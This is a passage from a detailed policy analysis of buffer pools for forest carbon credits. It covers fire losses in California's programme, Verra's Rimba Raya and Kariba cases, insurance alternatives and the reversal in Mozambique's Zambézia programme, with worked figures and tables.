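The accounting rules make the pool weaker than its size suggests. Most projects earn credits only for carbon above a baseline, but losses are measured against all the carbon in the forest. Suppose a forest holds 120 tonnes an acre against a baseline of 90, and so earns 30 credits an acre. If a fire kills a fifth of the trees, the forest loses 24 tonnes an acre, which cancels 24 of the 30 credits. In a sample of 74 projects, owners had contributed 16.8 percent of their credits to the pool, but this equaled only 4.5 percent of the carbon in their forests. The 4.5 percent figure makes the pool look weaker than it is, because a project can't have more credits cancelled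 than it has earned, but a moderate fire can still cancel most of them.

The study also questions the largest part of the pool, which covers financial and management failure. It cites an estimate that even companies with the best credit rating have about a 20 percent chance of default within 100 years, but owners contribute at most 9 percent for this risk. This comparison is weaker than the one for fire because a bankrupt owner's forest may pass to someone who keeps it standing.

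### Lionshead, Klamath East and Colville

Later reports from the burned projects made it possible to check these estimates. The longest wait has been for the report from Warm Springs, a project on tribal land in Oregon that burned in the Lionshead Fire of 2020. In *Carbon offsets burning*, Herbert, Stapp and colleagues (2020) used satellite data during the fire to estimate that it had burned 72 percent of the project area. An earlier fire nearby had killed almost half the trees in its path, so they put the loss at about 0.96 million credits. They also calculated that if a fire season did this much damage every four years, fire alone could empty the pool by 2100.

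The 2022 study raised the Lionshead estimate to at least 1.38 million. In 2023, Oregon Public Broadcasting reported that the project might be heading for termination. Termination would take 2.68 million credits from the pool, equal to all the credits the project had earned, according to *Another buffer pool update* (Badgley, 2023).

The rules gave the owner 23 months to submit a verified estimate of the remaining carbon. *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025) found that some 60 months after the fire, neither the owner nor CARB had made an estimate public. Two years earlier, CARB and the project's registry had told CarbonPlan that the owner had reported the loss properly, but that for technical reasons the information was not public. CARB's published balance for the pool still included the credits the agency would have to cancel. Badgley estimated that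 subtracting them would shrink the pool by roughly 10 percent.

The Klamath East project, also in Oregon, burned in the 2021 Bootleg Fire. Its paperwork lists a loss of 1.14 million tonnes, almost exactly the study's minimum estimate. Oregon Public Broadcasting confirmed that the project would end.

The largest losses came from Colville, in eastern Washington. The study had estimated a loss of 1.81 to 2.39 million tonnes for the project's sixth reporting period, but the project itself reported 3.18 million, plus 0.56 million for an earlier period that the study had left out (Badgley and Cullenward, 2022, *California forest carbon buffer pool update*). Strong winds had also blown down trees, and the official figure includes logging. Badgley (2023), in *Nearly a third of California’s forest offset buffer pool has gone*, described a third loss of 1.79 million tonnes, which brought Colville's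 total above 5.5 million.

| Project | 2022 estimate (million tonnes) | Later figure (million tonnes) | Basis of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | – | 0.85 | CARB's verification |
| Eddie Ranch | – | 0.28 | CARB's verification |
| Montesol | 0.22–0.27 | 0.21 | CARB's verification |
| Colville | 1.81–2.39 | 5.5 | Project's reports |
| Klamath East | At least 1.15 | 1.14 | Project's reports |
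| Warm Springs | At least 1.38 | 2.68 | All credits earned, if the project ends |

The later figures add up to nearly 11 million tonnes, about a third of the 33.5 million credits that owners had contributed by late 2023. Owners had contributed only 6.6 million of those credits to cover fire losses. By September 2025, Badgley estimated that fire had consumed almost 40 percent of the pool.

CARB's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026) lists 229.7 million forest credits in all. The 11 million credits lost over about ten years are nearly 5 percent of that total, or roughly half a percent a year. At that rate, even a 20 percent reserve would run out in year 45. Most of the loss came from two record fire seasons, so the next decade could be milder, but such seasons are becoming more likely as the climate warms.

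Colville could still draw far more credits from the pool. By late 2022, fires had reduced the carbon in its living trees from 82.7 to 73.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre, against a baseline of 62.8. If the carbon falls below that baseline, CARB will have to cancel as many credits as the project has earned, which was 15.2 million at the time, or about half the pool. Insurers normally avoid letting one member account for so much of their risk.

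### The case for the pool

The Climate Trust, a US non-profit that finances carbon projects, defended the pool after the fires of 2021. In *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects*, Keith (2021) accepted that the recent fires might take up to 6.8 million credits from the pool, but said that it held more than 30 million, from 143 projects in 23 states, and was growing every year. Keith argued that new projects in safer places, such as coastal Alaska and the Northeast, would make the pool more secure, and added that only about 1 percent of US forestland burns in a year, often mildly.

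Keith is right that the whole pool is available to cover fire losses, and Badgley and Cullenward agree that exhausting the fire contributions does not mean the pool is about to collapse. But the 1 percent figure supports the critics. If fires destroyed only a tenth of the carbon on the land they burned, they would destroy 0.1 percent of the total each year and nearly 10 percent in a century, more than double the highest fire contribution.

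Additions to the pool have not kept up with losses either. Owners added about 2.5 million credits between January 2022 and November 2023, while CarbonPlan's estimate of fire losses rose by 4 to 5 million. By July 2026, the pool held 27.9 million credits, fewer than when Keith wrote.

New projects also add forest that the pool must insure, so they strengthen it only if they contribute more credits than they are expected to lose. Owners of safe forests may well contribute more, since the contribution rates ignore location. Keith's argument therefore depends on those owners continuing to join, even though they subsidise forests more likely to burn.

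### The reserve a warmer climate would need

One decade of fires is a small sample for judging a 100-year guarantee. In *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (*Nature*, 2026), Wu, Badgley and colleagues used forest surveys, satellite data, climate simulations and machine learning to map the chance that a forest will lose at least 10 percent of its carbon at least once in the next century.

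UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change* summarises the maps. Climate change raises the share of the country projected to suffer such a loss from 10 to 33 percent for wildfire, from 19 to 21 percent for drought, and from 23 to 25 percent for insects. Broad areas of Idaho, Southern California, Arizona and New Mexico have at least an 80 percent chance of such a loss from fire, while forests in Ohio and New York are unlikely to suffer one.

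Wu and colleagues then applied the maps to 116 projects in California's programme. According to Tsinghua University, where Wu works, those projects would need a reserve of about 82.4 million credits to cover a century of fire, drought and insects, about 6.2 times what the researchers count as the projects' current reserve. The estimate depends on the climate scenario, the severity of the damage, and how much carbon survives in salvaged wood or returns as the forest regrows. Across these variations, the required reserve was 2.2 to 8.0 times the current one, with an average of 6.3.

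The factor of 6.2 implies a current reserve of only about 13 million credits for the 116 projects. Even if no other project drew on CARB's whole pool of 27.9 million credits, it would cover only about a third of the 82.4 million required. The required reserve is more than a third of all the forest credits in CARB's 2026 report, so the 116 projects would have to set aside an even larger share of their own credits.

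Badgley and Cullenward helped write the study, so it is not an independent check on CarbonPlan's work. It reaches the same conclusion, but from modelled future losses rather than recorded fires.

The maps could also help fix the problem. William Anderegg, the senior author, suggests directing new projects to places where forests are likely to last. CARB could encourage this by basing each project's contribution to the buffer pool on the risk at its location. Projects in safe forests would then no longer cover losses in dangerous ones, though owners in the most fire-prone areas might have to contribute so many credits that they would not join.

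### New rules in 2026

CARB has so far changed how owners report and prove losses, but not how much they contribute to the reserve. Its board approved the changes in May 2026 (CARB, *Submission of Proposed Cap-and-Invest Regulation Amendments*, 2026), and they took effect on 1 September (ICAP, *Québec tightens updates its cap-and-trade regulation*, 2026).

CARB's *Appendix 5*, which contains its replies to public comments, explains the new deadlines. An owner has two months to notify CARB of a loss, 24 months to measure it and 30 months to have it verified. For a wildfire, these periods start when firefighters contain the fire. The previous limit for a verified estimate was 23 months, so the public may now wait longer for official figures. CARB wanted to leave enough time for complex cases and for burned land that is unsafe to enter. A registry must publish the documents within 10 working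 days of approving the verification of a loss, which could prevent another lack of official information like the one after the Lionshead fire.

Another change requires owners measuring a loss to use methods that are more likely to overstate than understate the carbon still in the forest. CARB wants to avoid cancelling credits for losses that exist only because of measurement error. A coalition of forest carbon businesses objected that overstating the remaining carbon understates the loss. The pool would keep more credits, but some carbon dioxide from real fires would go uncompensated. CARB kept the requirement and left the question for a future rulemaking.

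Slow-moving diseases pose a similar problem. To draw on the pool, an owner must show that a loss occurred within a particular reporting period, and cannot combine deaths from several periods into one claim. Anew, a company that develops forest projects, argued that this makes it practically impossible to claim for pests and disease. CARB replied that if too much time passes, a verifier may be unable to establish what killed the trees. If Anew is right, the pool might never cover much of the tanoak loss in the 2022 scenarios, in which case its balance would not reflect the full damage to the forests it insures.

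The latest balance is 27,921,063 credits, as of 2 July 2026. CARB's report does not break this down by fire, so it does not show whether CARB has deducted the Lionshead loss. The contribution rates are part of separate forest rules, which CARB must review by the start of 2029.

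## Rimba Raya and Kariba, where a project burned and another left its registry

A state regulator oversees California's forest credits under state law. Elsewhere, private organisations issue most of the credits that companies buy voluntarily. The largest is Verra, a non-profit that sets crediting rules and runs a registry, a public record of who holds each credit. Its forest projects contribute to a shared buffer pool, as California's do, but Verra's power over a developer comes only from rules the developer agreed to when it joined.

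### A quarter of the forest

Rimba Raya covers 47,237 hectares of southern Borneo. Much of its forest stands on peat, a waterlogged soil of partly decayed plants that can hold far more carbon than the trees above it. The project began in 2011 to keep oil palm plantations off the land. *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned* (Badgley, 2026) reports that the project has since generated more than 33.6 million credits. *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned* (Lang, 2026) reports that Volkswagen bought 9 million of those credits in 2023 and that Indonesia's government revoked the project's licence in 2024.

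Fires entered the project in mid-August 2026, during a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to Indonesia. Badgley calculated from NASA satellite fire data that the fires had burned just over 25 percent of the project area by late November, when they seemed mostly under control.

Nobody has yet measured the carbon lost. For a rough figure, Badgley turned to a smaller fire in 2010 and 2011, for which the project had reported a loss of 47.1 credits per hectare:

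0.25 × 47,237 hectares × 47.1 credits per hectare ≈ 556,000 credits

This is less than 2 percent of the credits issued, but the estimate assumes that the 2026 fires were about as severe as the earlier ones. On peat, severity depends largely on how deep the fire burns. Tropical peat typically contains about 0.1 grams of dry matter per cubic centimetre, a little over half of it carbon, so each centimetre burned releases roughly 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. Burning less than 2.5 centimetres of peat would therefore release 47.1 tonnes per hectare, even if no trees burned.

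The true loss could be much larger, but only a survey of the peat can determine it. La Niña, the wet counterpart of El Niño, prevailed for most of 2010 and 2011, and peat burns deeper when drought lowers the water table. If the 2026 fires burned 16 centimetres deep across a quarter of the project, they released about 3.8 million tonnes. The reversal would be smaller, because the baseline land would also have lost carbon and some ground inside the burned area may not have burned.

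### Buffer credits on hold

Rimba Raya had contributed 3.8 million credits to Verra's pool, nearly seven times Badgley's estimate of the loss. Verra would normally cancel some of these credits after a fire, but it had already put them all "on hold", which makes them unavailable to cover losses. Badgley does not know why, but suggests the project's legal troubles may be the reason. Lang's article, published on 2 December, includes no response from Verra to the fires.

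If the hold stays in place, Verra could cover the loss with credits that other projects contributed to the pool, while Rimba Raya's own contributions sat unused. The pool had 72 million available credits in October 2025 (Badgley, Allen and Chay, 2025, *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*), so a loss of 556,000 would take less than 1 percent.

Verra might also have trouble deciding whether the loss was avoidable. Drought made the forest flammable, but a villager told the Austrian broadcaster ORF in 2024 that people were still setting fires there and that the project area burned almost every year. A developer that has lost its licence may lack the legal right or the money to keep fire crews on the land.

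### Kariba's excess credits

Verra suspended Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe, in October 2023 after a *New Yorker* article made serious allegations about it. The dispute did not arise from a fire. The developer, Carbon Green Investments (CGI), withdrew Kariba from the registry in 2024 while Verra was still investigating.

Kariba's baseline came from a reference area, a stretch of similar land outside the project. CGI predicted how much of that land people would clear, and the project earned credits based on the prediction. Under the rules, developers must later compare the prediction with actual clearing and deduct any excess credits from future ones. In September 2025, Verra reported after a review that people had cleared far less of the reference area than predicted, and that 15.2 million of the 26.8 million credits issued for sale or use were excess.

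| Kariba's verified credits | Number | Verra's response |
|---|---|---|
| Issued, not counted as excess | 11,602,433 | Left valid |
| Issued in excess and already used by buyers | 10,321,531 | Left valid, but asked CGI to buy and cancel replacements |
| Issued in excess and still in accounts | 4,898,989 | Invited holders to cancel them, and asked CGI to replace the rest |
| Verified but never issued | 10,083,263 | Removed permanently |
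| Contributed to the buffer pool | 5,049,473 | Cancelled |
| Total | 41,955,689 | |

An excess credit differs from a reversal because the carbon saving it represents never happened. Verra had said earlier that it could use the pool to cover a reversal, but could require the developer to compensate for excess credits. A spokesperson later told Trellis that the pool "was never designed to compensate for over-issuance of credits". Verra cancelled Kariba's 5 million buffer credits for a different reason. The project had left its registry, and Verra chose to assume that some forest might since have been lost. It would normally have waited for confirmation.

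The Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay complained in *Carbon Cover Up* that Verra had published neither its full report nor evidence for its figures. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot check a finding that wiped out more than half of the issued credits. But NewsDay was wrong to write that Verra had cancelled all of Kariba's credits, because the credits buyers had already used remain valid.

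A second review covered trophy hunting, the sharing of income with local communities, and the project's finances. South Pole, the company that had brought Kariba's credits to market, reports that the auditors found no evidence of a breach in any of the three. The auditors were re-examining their own earlier work, so the review was not fully independent.

### What nobody can enforce after an exit

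While a project is enrolled, Verra can withhold new credits until the developer has made up the excess, and can suspend the developer's account, but neither threat works on a developer that has left. Badgley and colleagues estimate that replacing the 10.3 million used credits with the cheapest forest credits, at about $3.60 each, would cost around $37 million. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets at the start of 2025. South Pole volunteered to cancel 2.5 million credits, but Verra's announcement set no deadline for CGI to make up the excess.

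The rules can even reward leaving. A developer that has sold too many credits can stay, pay for staff and audits, and hand over its new credits until it has cleared the debt, or it can leave and keep the money. At Kariba, the review upheld 11.6 million credits from more than a decade of work and found 15.2 million in excess. At that corrected rate, repaying the excess would have taken longer than the project had existed, even if every new credit had gone to repayment. Badgley and colleagues warn that other developers could seek excess credits early and leave when staying is no longer profitable.

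Verra also lost its means of protecting the forest behind the 11.6 million remaining credits, because CGI no longer has a duty to Verra to prevent clearing, file reports or admit auditors. Verra still plans to check for deforestation periodically with its long-term monitoring system, and to cancel more pool credits if losses exceed Kariba's own contribution. That contribution equals about 44 percent of the 11.6 million, so other projects' credits would have to cover any further losses. A state that left an AI agreement could likewise stop admitting inspectors when the payer most needed them.

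The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality standards for crediting programmes, has received a proposal for such cases. According to ICVCM's *Integrity Council launches follow-up work program to refine permanence requirements*, a project that stops monitoring would owe compensation equal to its past contributions to the pool. Verra cancelled the same amount for Kariba. The rule is clear, but it would do little to deter a developer from leaving, because the developer has already handed over those credits and would lose only the chance of getting some of them back later.

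### A reserve with the same weaknesses as the credits it insures

Kariba's buffer credits came from the same verified total as the credits it sold. If 57 percent of each group was excess, only about 2.2 million of the 5 million cancelled buffer credits represented real savings. Cancelling a credit makes up for a burned tonne only if the credit represented a tonne actually kept out of the atmosphere. When four credits in ten are real, a programme has to cancel 250 to make up for 100 tonnes.

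This weakness affects the whole pool, because other projects used similar methods to predict deforestation. Badgley and colleagues cite a newspaper investigation that estimated that roughly 90 percent of the credits under four of Verra's tropical forest methods were issued in error. Verra disputed that figure. But even if the error rate were much lower, the 72 million credits in the pool would make up for far fewer than 72 million tonnes.

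Using the pool for excess credits as well would drain it quickly. REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that covering Kariba could take 38 to 51 percent of the pool. Verra objected that the pool held far more credits than Kariba had ever received. Both claims can be true, and Kariba was only one project.

Legal disputes can make reserve credits unavailable just when a project needs them, as happened with the hold on Rimba Raya's credits. If a government revoked many projects' licences at once, Verra might face many claims while the contributions from those projects were on hold.

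Weather also links the reserve to the credits it insures. The drought that dried out Rimba Raya threatened Katingan, another large project in the region, although Badgley found that it looked relatively untouched. BeZero Carbon, a company that rates carbon credits, compared the boundaries of nearly 1,000 forest projects with satellite records of burned land. In 2024, fire affected 18 percent of the projects, the highest share since the records began in 2001, and 72 percent experienced worse drought than average. An average of 1.6 percent of project area burned.

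In the next fire season, from March 2025 to February 2026, the global burned area was 18 percent below the 2002 to 2024 average, according to *State of Wildfires 2025–2026*, an annual scientific assessment published in November 2026. Even so, the assessment found that 2.7 million hectares burned inside carbon projects, as Marsh (2026) reports in *State of Wildfires report shows 2.7 million HA burned*. That is about 57 times the area of Rimba Raya, whose own fires came after the season ended. The 2.7 million hectares are a measure of burned land rather than lost carbon, and projects may lose few credits where forests burn lightly.

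BeZero, which has a commercial interest in how buyers judge the risk, helped to fund the assessment and supplied its analysis of carbon projects. But fires can damage projects even in a year when the global total is low. TerraFIRMA's *Record-breaking 2025 Iberian Fire Season was three times larger* (2026) attributes the low total to less burning in African savannas, while Canada had its third extreme fire year in a row. Douglas Kelley, one of the assessment's scientists, says that climate change most clearly affects the most extreme fires rather than average fire activity. A falling global average therefore gives a buffer pool little protection against extreme fire years.

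ICVCM has also received a proposal to stress-test buffer pools, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a crisis. Besides counting credits, the test would need to determine how many are available, how many represent real savings, and how many come from forests that the same drought could burn.

### Insurance and funds in place of the pool

Verra began a three-year pilot in December 2025 that lets developers replace their contributions to the buffer pool with private insurance or a dedicated fund. *VCS Program Durability Pilot to Address Non-permanence Risk* sets out the terms.

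Every forest project must first pass Verra's risk tool, which normally determines how many credits the project gives to the pool. The tool scores internal risks such as weak finances, external risks such as land disputes, and natural risks such as fire. A project cannot earn credits if it scores above 35 for internal risk, 20 for external risk, 35 for natural risk or 60 overall. Developers must plan for at least 40 years and hold legal agreements securing their right to operate across the whole area. These agreements lower the risk of a dispute, but they cannot stop a government from revoking a licence later.

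| | Insurance | Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money | A regulated insurer, normally with an investment-grade credit rating | An investment-grade bank |
| Size | Cover equal to the number or value of all credits issued under the policy | A fee on each credit, with an independent statement that the fund could pay for a reversal |
| Duration | At least three years, renewable | No minimum stated |
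| Risks covered | Those the policy names | Those the fund names |
| Trigger | Notice from Verra of a confirmed reversal | Notice from Verra of a confirmed reversal |

By July 2026, Verra had approved policy wording from two insurers, CarbonPool and Kita, according to its *Advancing Digital Solutions, Durability, & Jurisdictional REDD* (2026). It has also approved a policy from a third, Artio. Credits from the pilot carry an "innovation" label but do not currently qualify for ICVCM's quality label or for the scheme that airlines use to offset emissions from international flights.

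If a project moves from the pool to insurance, the pool and the insurer split any later loss. In Verra's example, a project has received 1,000 credits under the pool and 500 under insurance when it suffers a reversal of 250 tonnes. The pool covers two-thirds of the loss, or 167 credits, and the insurer pays to replace the other 83.

Drought fires do not destroy an insurer's money, and a dispute over a forest licence does not freeze it. Unlike California's pool, an insurer also has a reason to charge more for riskier forests. But the pilot requires developers to make up reversals by cancelling other Verra credits, so they may spend the payout on credits that are themselves excess. A policy can also exclude some risks, so a developer could be insured against fire but not against losing its licence.

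Cover based on value can also fall short if the price of credits rises. Suppose a developer insures 100,000 credits at $5 each and a severe fire season destroys the forest. If demand for replacements has pushed their price to $10, the $500,000 payout buys only 50,000, and the developer must pay for the rest.

A three-year policy is also short for a project that has to last 40 years, because the insurer can raise its price or refuse to renew after a run of bad fires. Carbon Pulse's *Forest carbon projects must plan for extreme climate conditions, study warns* (2025) reports a London insurer's advice that developers plan for severe conditions rather than historical norms. Insurers have an interest in giving that advice, but if they follow it themselves, cover for the forests most likely to burn could become very expensive.

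When nobody replaces the lost carbon, the buyers bear the loss. Verra marks the affected credits as reversed, in proportion across all holders, who cannot sell or use them until someone supplies replacements. If a company has already used its credits, Verra tells it only that it should report the reversal. The project receives no new credits until the developer has made up the loss, but this penalty would again mean little to a developer ready to leave.

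Verra will decide after three years whether to allow these substitutes permanently. If it ends the pilot, projects may rejoin the pool without contributing for the years they were away, but the pool will not cover credits issued in those years. Once the policies covering those credits expired, buyers would have to rely on the developer to replace any lost carbon.

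## Mozambique, where a government programme lost more than it had been credited with

Private developers received the payments at Rimba Raya and Kariba, but in Zambézia, a province of central Mozambique, the national government did. The buyer was the Carbon Fund of the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, a World Bank trust fund that uses money from 11 donors to buy credits from 15 forest countries. Each country runs a jurisdictional programme. Such a programme measures results across a whole country, state or province instead of a single project, so it still counts the loss if farmers stop clearing one valley and start on the next.

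The Zambézia programme covers nine districts with a combined area of 5.3 million hectares, about half of it forest. In January 2019, Mozambique and the World Bank agreed that the fund would pay up to $50 million for results achieved between 2018 and 2024, buying up to 10 million credits at $5 each.

### Two good years and three bad ones

The baseline of 5.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide is the average yearly emission from deforestation between 2005 and 2015. Counsell and Kill's *Crooked Carbon Business*, a series of critical briefings on carbon projects, compares it with the yearly emissions in the programme's own monitoring reports. The last column adds up the savings since 2018.

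| Year | Actual emissions (million tonnes) | Saved against baseline | Total saved since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.98 | +3.27 | 3.27 |
| 2019 | 2.47 | +2.78 | 6.05 |
| 2020 | 7.16 | −1.91 | 4.15 |
| 2021 | 11.33 | −6.07 | −1.93 |
| 2022 | 6.65 | −1.39 | −3.32 |

Mozambique was the first country the fund paid. In October 2021 it received $6.4 million for 1.29 million tonnes, all saved between May and December 2018, before the two sides had signed the contract. The saving may have been gone by the time the money arrived. If farmers cleared at an even pace through 2021, the total saved since 2018 reached zero in early September. Clearing is seasonal, so the date could be earlier or later, but the payment and the loss fell in the same year.

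The second sale covered 2019 and 2020 and earned Mozambique about $2.4 million. Emissions had already exceeded the baseline in 2020. Because the programme reported both years together, the facility subtracted the 2020 excess from the 2019 saving before issuing credits. If the programme had reported each year separately, Mozambique would have received far more credits for 2019 and then suffered a reversal in 2020.

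In November 2023, Mozambique reported that emissions in 2021 and 2022 had exceeded the baseline by about 7.46 million tonnes. Aster Global's *Verification Report* (2026) confirmed that figure in January 2026. The auditors interviewed staff by video and checked a sample of the satellite images behind the figures, but did not visit the country. They put the uncertainty at 40 percent. A loss 40 percent smaller would still have been about 4.5 million tonnes, more than the programme had saved up to then.

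### Why farmers cleared the forest

Shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear a plot, use it for a few seasons and move on, caused more than 80 percent of the deforestation. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *ER Monitoring Report (ER-MR)* (2025) also points to farmers in and around the programme area growing more pigeon peas for export to Asia.

The same report speculates that the COVID-19 pandemic drove people who had lost work in towns to clear land for food. Its evidence is anecdotal and includes the case of at least one farmer near the city of Mocuba who had lost an income there. Aster Global repeats the explanation more firmly but adds no evidence. Emissions did fall in 2022 as restrictions eased, though they stayed above the baseline.

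Very little of the fund's money had reached the people doing the clearing. Mozambique had promised 70 percent of its net income to community projects, but it invited communities to apply only in November 2021, near the end of the worst year. *Mozambique's Carbon Credits* (2024), a study by the Mozambican watchdog Centre for Public Integrity (CIP), reports that the government distributed about $580,000 in 2022, all of it to provincial and district authorities and a national park. By November 2023, the government had passed on another $1 million.

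The farmers had not been paid, so Zambézia is a poor test of whether paying farmers keeps forests standing. It does test whether a contract with a government changes how much forest people clear. Clearing reached more than double the baseline rate, even though separate World Bank projects were already funding farm advice, tree planting and land titles in the same districts.

In California, a landowner who cuts down credited trees has to replace the credits. The facility has no such rule for governments. Its buffer pool covers losses from human activity as well as natural disturbances, so nobody had to decide whether Mozambique could have prevented the clearing. That would have been difficult to settle, since the state did not cut the trees and had no easy way to stop thousands of small farmers. But this coverage also means other countries insure a government against the effects of its own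 policies.

### What the facility holds back

The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *Buffer Guidelines* (version 4.4, 2026) require each country to put part of its result into two reserves. Between 0 and 15 percent goes into an uncertainty reserve, depending on how precise the measurements are. Between 10 and 40 percent of the remainder then goes into the buffer pool, depending on the risk of reversal. Aster Global worked under version 4.2.1, from March 2025, but the Zambézia accounts drawn up under it use the same risk categories and limit on liability as version 4.4.

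| Source of risk | Possible share | Zambézia |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | 10% | 10% |
| Weak support from communities and other groups | 0, 5 or 10% | 10% |
| Weak institutions or poor coordination | 0, 5 or 10% | 5% |
| Failure to deal with the causes of clearing | 0, 3 or 5% | 5% |
| Fire, storms, drought and other natural events | 0, 3 or 5% | 5% |
| Total | 10–40% | 35% |

The programme's totals imply that the facility applied an uncertainty rate of 4 percent to the 2018 result and 15 percent to the 2019 and 2020 results. The facility uses the 15 percent rate when the margin of error is larger than the estimated saving.

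| Thousand tonnes, rounded | 2018 | 2019–2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved against baseline | 3,271 | 876 | 4,146 |
| Uncertainty reserve | 131 | 131 | 262 |
| Buffer pool | 1,099 | 260 | 1,359 |
| Left to sell | 2,041 | 484 | 2,525 |
| Bought by the fund | 1,286 | 484 | 1,770 |

The fund bought fewer credits than Mozambique had to sell because its contract counted results only from 16 May 2018. It bought 1,286,049 credits for that year, the share of the sellable total that fell after that date, which left about 755,000 from the earlier months.

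Zambézia set aside 35 percent of its results, close to the maximum, so the risk scoring had correctly rated the programme as high-risk. But that share can cover only about a third of a total loss, and other members of the pool have to cover the rest.

### Which credits the facility cancels

When a country suffers a reversal, the number of credits the facility must cancel is the smaller of two amounts:

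- T₀ − T₁, where T₀ is the total saving before the period and T₁ is the total after it
- C + P + U + R, where C is the number of sellable credits the country has generated, P its contributions to the pool, U its uncertainty reserve, and R any credits it has handed over to refill the pool after earlier losses

For Zambézia, the first amount is 4,146,258 − (−3,317,943) = 7,464,201 tonnes. The second is 2,524,661 + 1,359,433 + 262,163 + 0 = 4,146,257. The facility therefore has to cancel 4,146,257 credits, the entire result it had verified for the first three years.

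Under version 4.4, it takes them in this order:

1. the credits Mozambique put in the buffer pool: 1,359,433
2. Mozambique's uncertainty reserve: 262,163
3. any credits Mozambique still holds and has not promised to a buyer: up to 754,854
4. credits that other countries put in the pool: the remainder

If Mozambique still has all its unsold credits, the remainder is 1,769,807, the same number the fund bought, and if it has none, the remainder is 2,524,661. Other countries would therefore bear between 43 and 61 percent of the cancellation. They would take the loss when their own contracts end, because each may then move its share of what is left in the pool to a successor reserve.

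The figures for the loss measure different things. The 7.46 million tonnes are the emissions above the baseline in 2021 and 2022, and the 4.15 million are the earlier savings that those emissions wiped out. The *Forest Carbon Partnership Facility Carbon Fund Annual Review 2024-2025*, by Britain's energy department (DESNZ), a donor, gives a figure of about 1.7 million, which covers only the credits the fund bought. The review was written in November 2025, before the auditors had finished, and concluded that the reversal had not damaged the wider programme, because the pool held 22 million credits.

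The pool can absorb the loss. Cancelling 4.15 million credits would use about 19 percent of the pool's 22 million, compared with 8 percent under the department's figure. But 19 percent is a large share for one of 15 members, and if the pandemic did drive the clearing, the same shock could have hit all 15 at once.

### The 3.3 million tonnes nobody owes

Under the limit on liability, Mozambique owes no credits for the 3.3 million tonnes by which emissions exceeded the baseline over the five years as a whole. The facility classes this excess as non-performance, for which Mozambique earns nothing.

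The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility reasons that a country can reverse only savings that an auditor has verified. This is fair from the buyer's side, because once the saving the fund had paid for was gone, further clearing could not take away anything else it had bought. A country that had never joined the programme would owe nothing for clearing above its historical average, and few governments would sign a contract that exposed them to unlimited claims.

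But the limit removes the penalty just when a programme is failing worst. Mozambique reached it during 2021. The remaining 1.9 million tonnes of excess that year, and the 1.4 million in 2022, added nothing to its debt. If emissions in 2022 had been twice as high, the facility would have cancelled the same number of credits.

### Repaying out of later results

Mozambique owes the reserves credits and is supposed to replenish them. After a small, early reversal, a country hands over all its new credits until it has repaid half the debt, and can then sell up to 30 percent of what it generates while it repays the rest. If the reversal comes in the third year or later, or exceeds half the country's net contributions to the pool, the country can sell nothing until it has repaid everything. Zambézia's reversal met both conditions. A country first repays the credits that were taken from other countries.

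When the debtor is a state, replenishment spares the payer from having to sue a government or recover money the government has already spent. It also gives a country that wants to keep selling credits a reason to cooperate. Mozambique had some chance of repaying its debt. If the facility cancels the country's unsold credits, the amount to replenish is about 3.4 million, slightly more than the programme saved in 2018 alone.

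But a country can repay only if it produces new savings before the end of the crediting period, the years for which a programme can earn credits. Zambézia's ended on 31 December 2024, and the auditors confirmed the loss 13 months later. *Evaluation of community benefits and budget transparency* (Rodrigues and Novela, 2026), a second study for the Centre for Public Integrity, lists no emission reductions for 2023 and 2024. Mozambique asked in December 2025 to extend the contract by six months, but an extension would not by itself create new savings or reopen the crediting period.

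At the end of the contract, the facility can cancel unsold credits to reduce an unpaid debt, but in Zambézia it would already have used those credits in the third step of the cancellation. After that, the other countries' contributions are lost.

The rule also weakens a country's incentive to recover. A government with a large debt has to pay for forest protection while all the resulting credits go to the reserves, much as Kariba's developer would have had to work for years without income. Replenishment would work even less well in an AI agreement, because a state that had permanently resumed development would have no later restraint to make up for the loss.

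### Whether Mozambique had to return the money

The World Bank's *Amendment N.2 to the Carbon Fund of the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility* (2025), signed in late June and early July, cites a significant reversal and cuts the contract from 10 million credits to 1,769,807. The fund had already agreed to take that many for 2018 to 2020, and at $5 each they are worth about $8.8 million. The amendment also sets the minimum delivery for 2021 and 2022 at zero, so Mozambique no longer fell short of a target for those years.

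The amendment contains no demand for repayment. By keeping the earlier credits in the contract at full price, the World Bank treated their sale as valid even though the savings behind them had disappeared. All other terms stayed in force, including the World Bank's *General Conditions Applicable to Emission Reductions Payment Agreements* (2014), a non-negotiable part of every contract with the fund. Any duty to return money would have to come from those conditions. The buffer rules refer to them only for losses too big for the pool, and the pool was large enough to cover this loss.

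Mozambique will therefore probably keep what it was paid, and its main financial loss is probably the chance to earn the other $41 million. It had already lost most of that chance, because the fund pays only for results. It is less certain when Mozambique received the last of the $8.8 million. CIP counted $7.0 million as paid by June 2024, and DESNZ does not list Mozambique among the countries paid in the following 12 months.

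It is also unclear whether the facility has cancelled the credits. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility promised in *Addressing potential reversals from Mozambique’s ER Program* (2023) to cancel them once an auditor had confirmed the loss, using the newest version of the buffer rules at that time. Aster Global wrote in January 2026 that the credits still needed to be cancelled. By then, Mozambique and the other members of the pool had waited more than two years without knowing which rules would determine how they shared the loss.

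### What the critics and the World Bank conclude

Counsell and Kill think the programme was badly designed from the start. They add the fund's first payment to earlier spending on preparation and on a related forest project to get about $60 million, or nearly $47 for each of the first 1.28 million tonnes. This overstates the price of the credits, because the forest project also worked in another province and paid for plantations and other activities. However, the emission reductions counted in the calculation have since been reversed.

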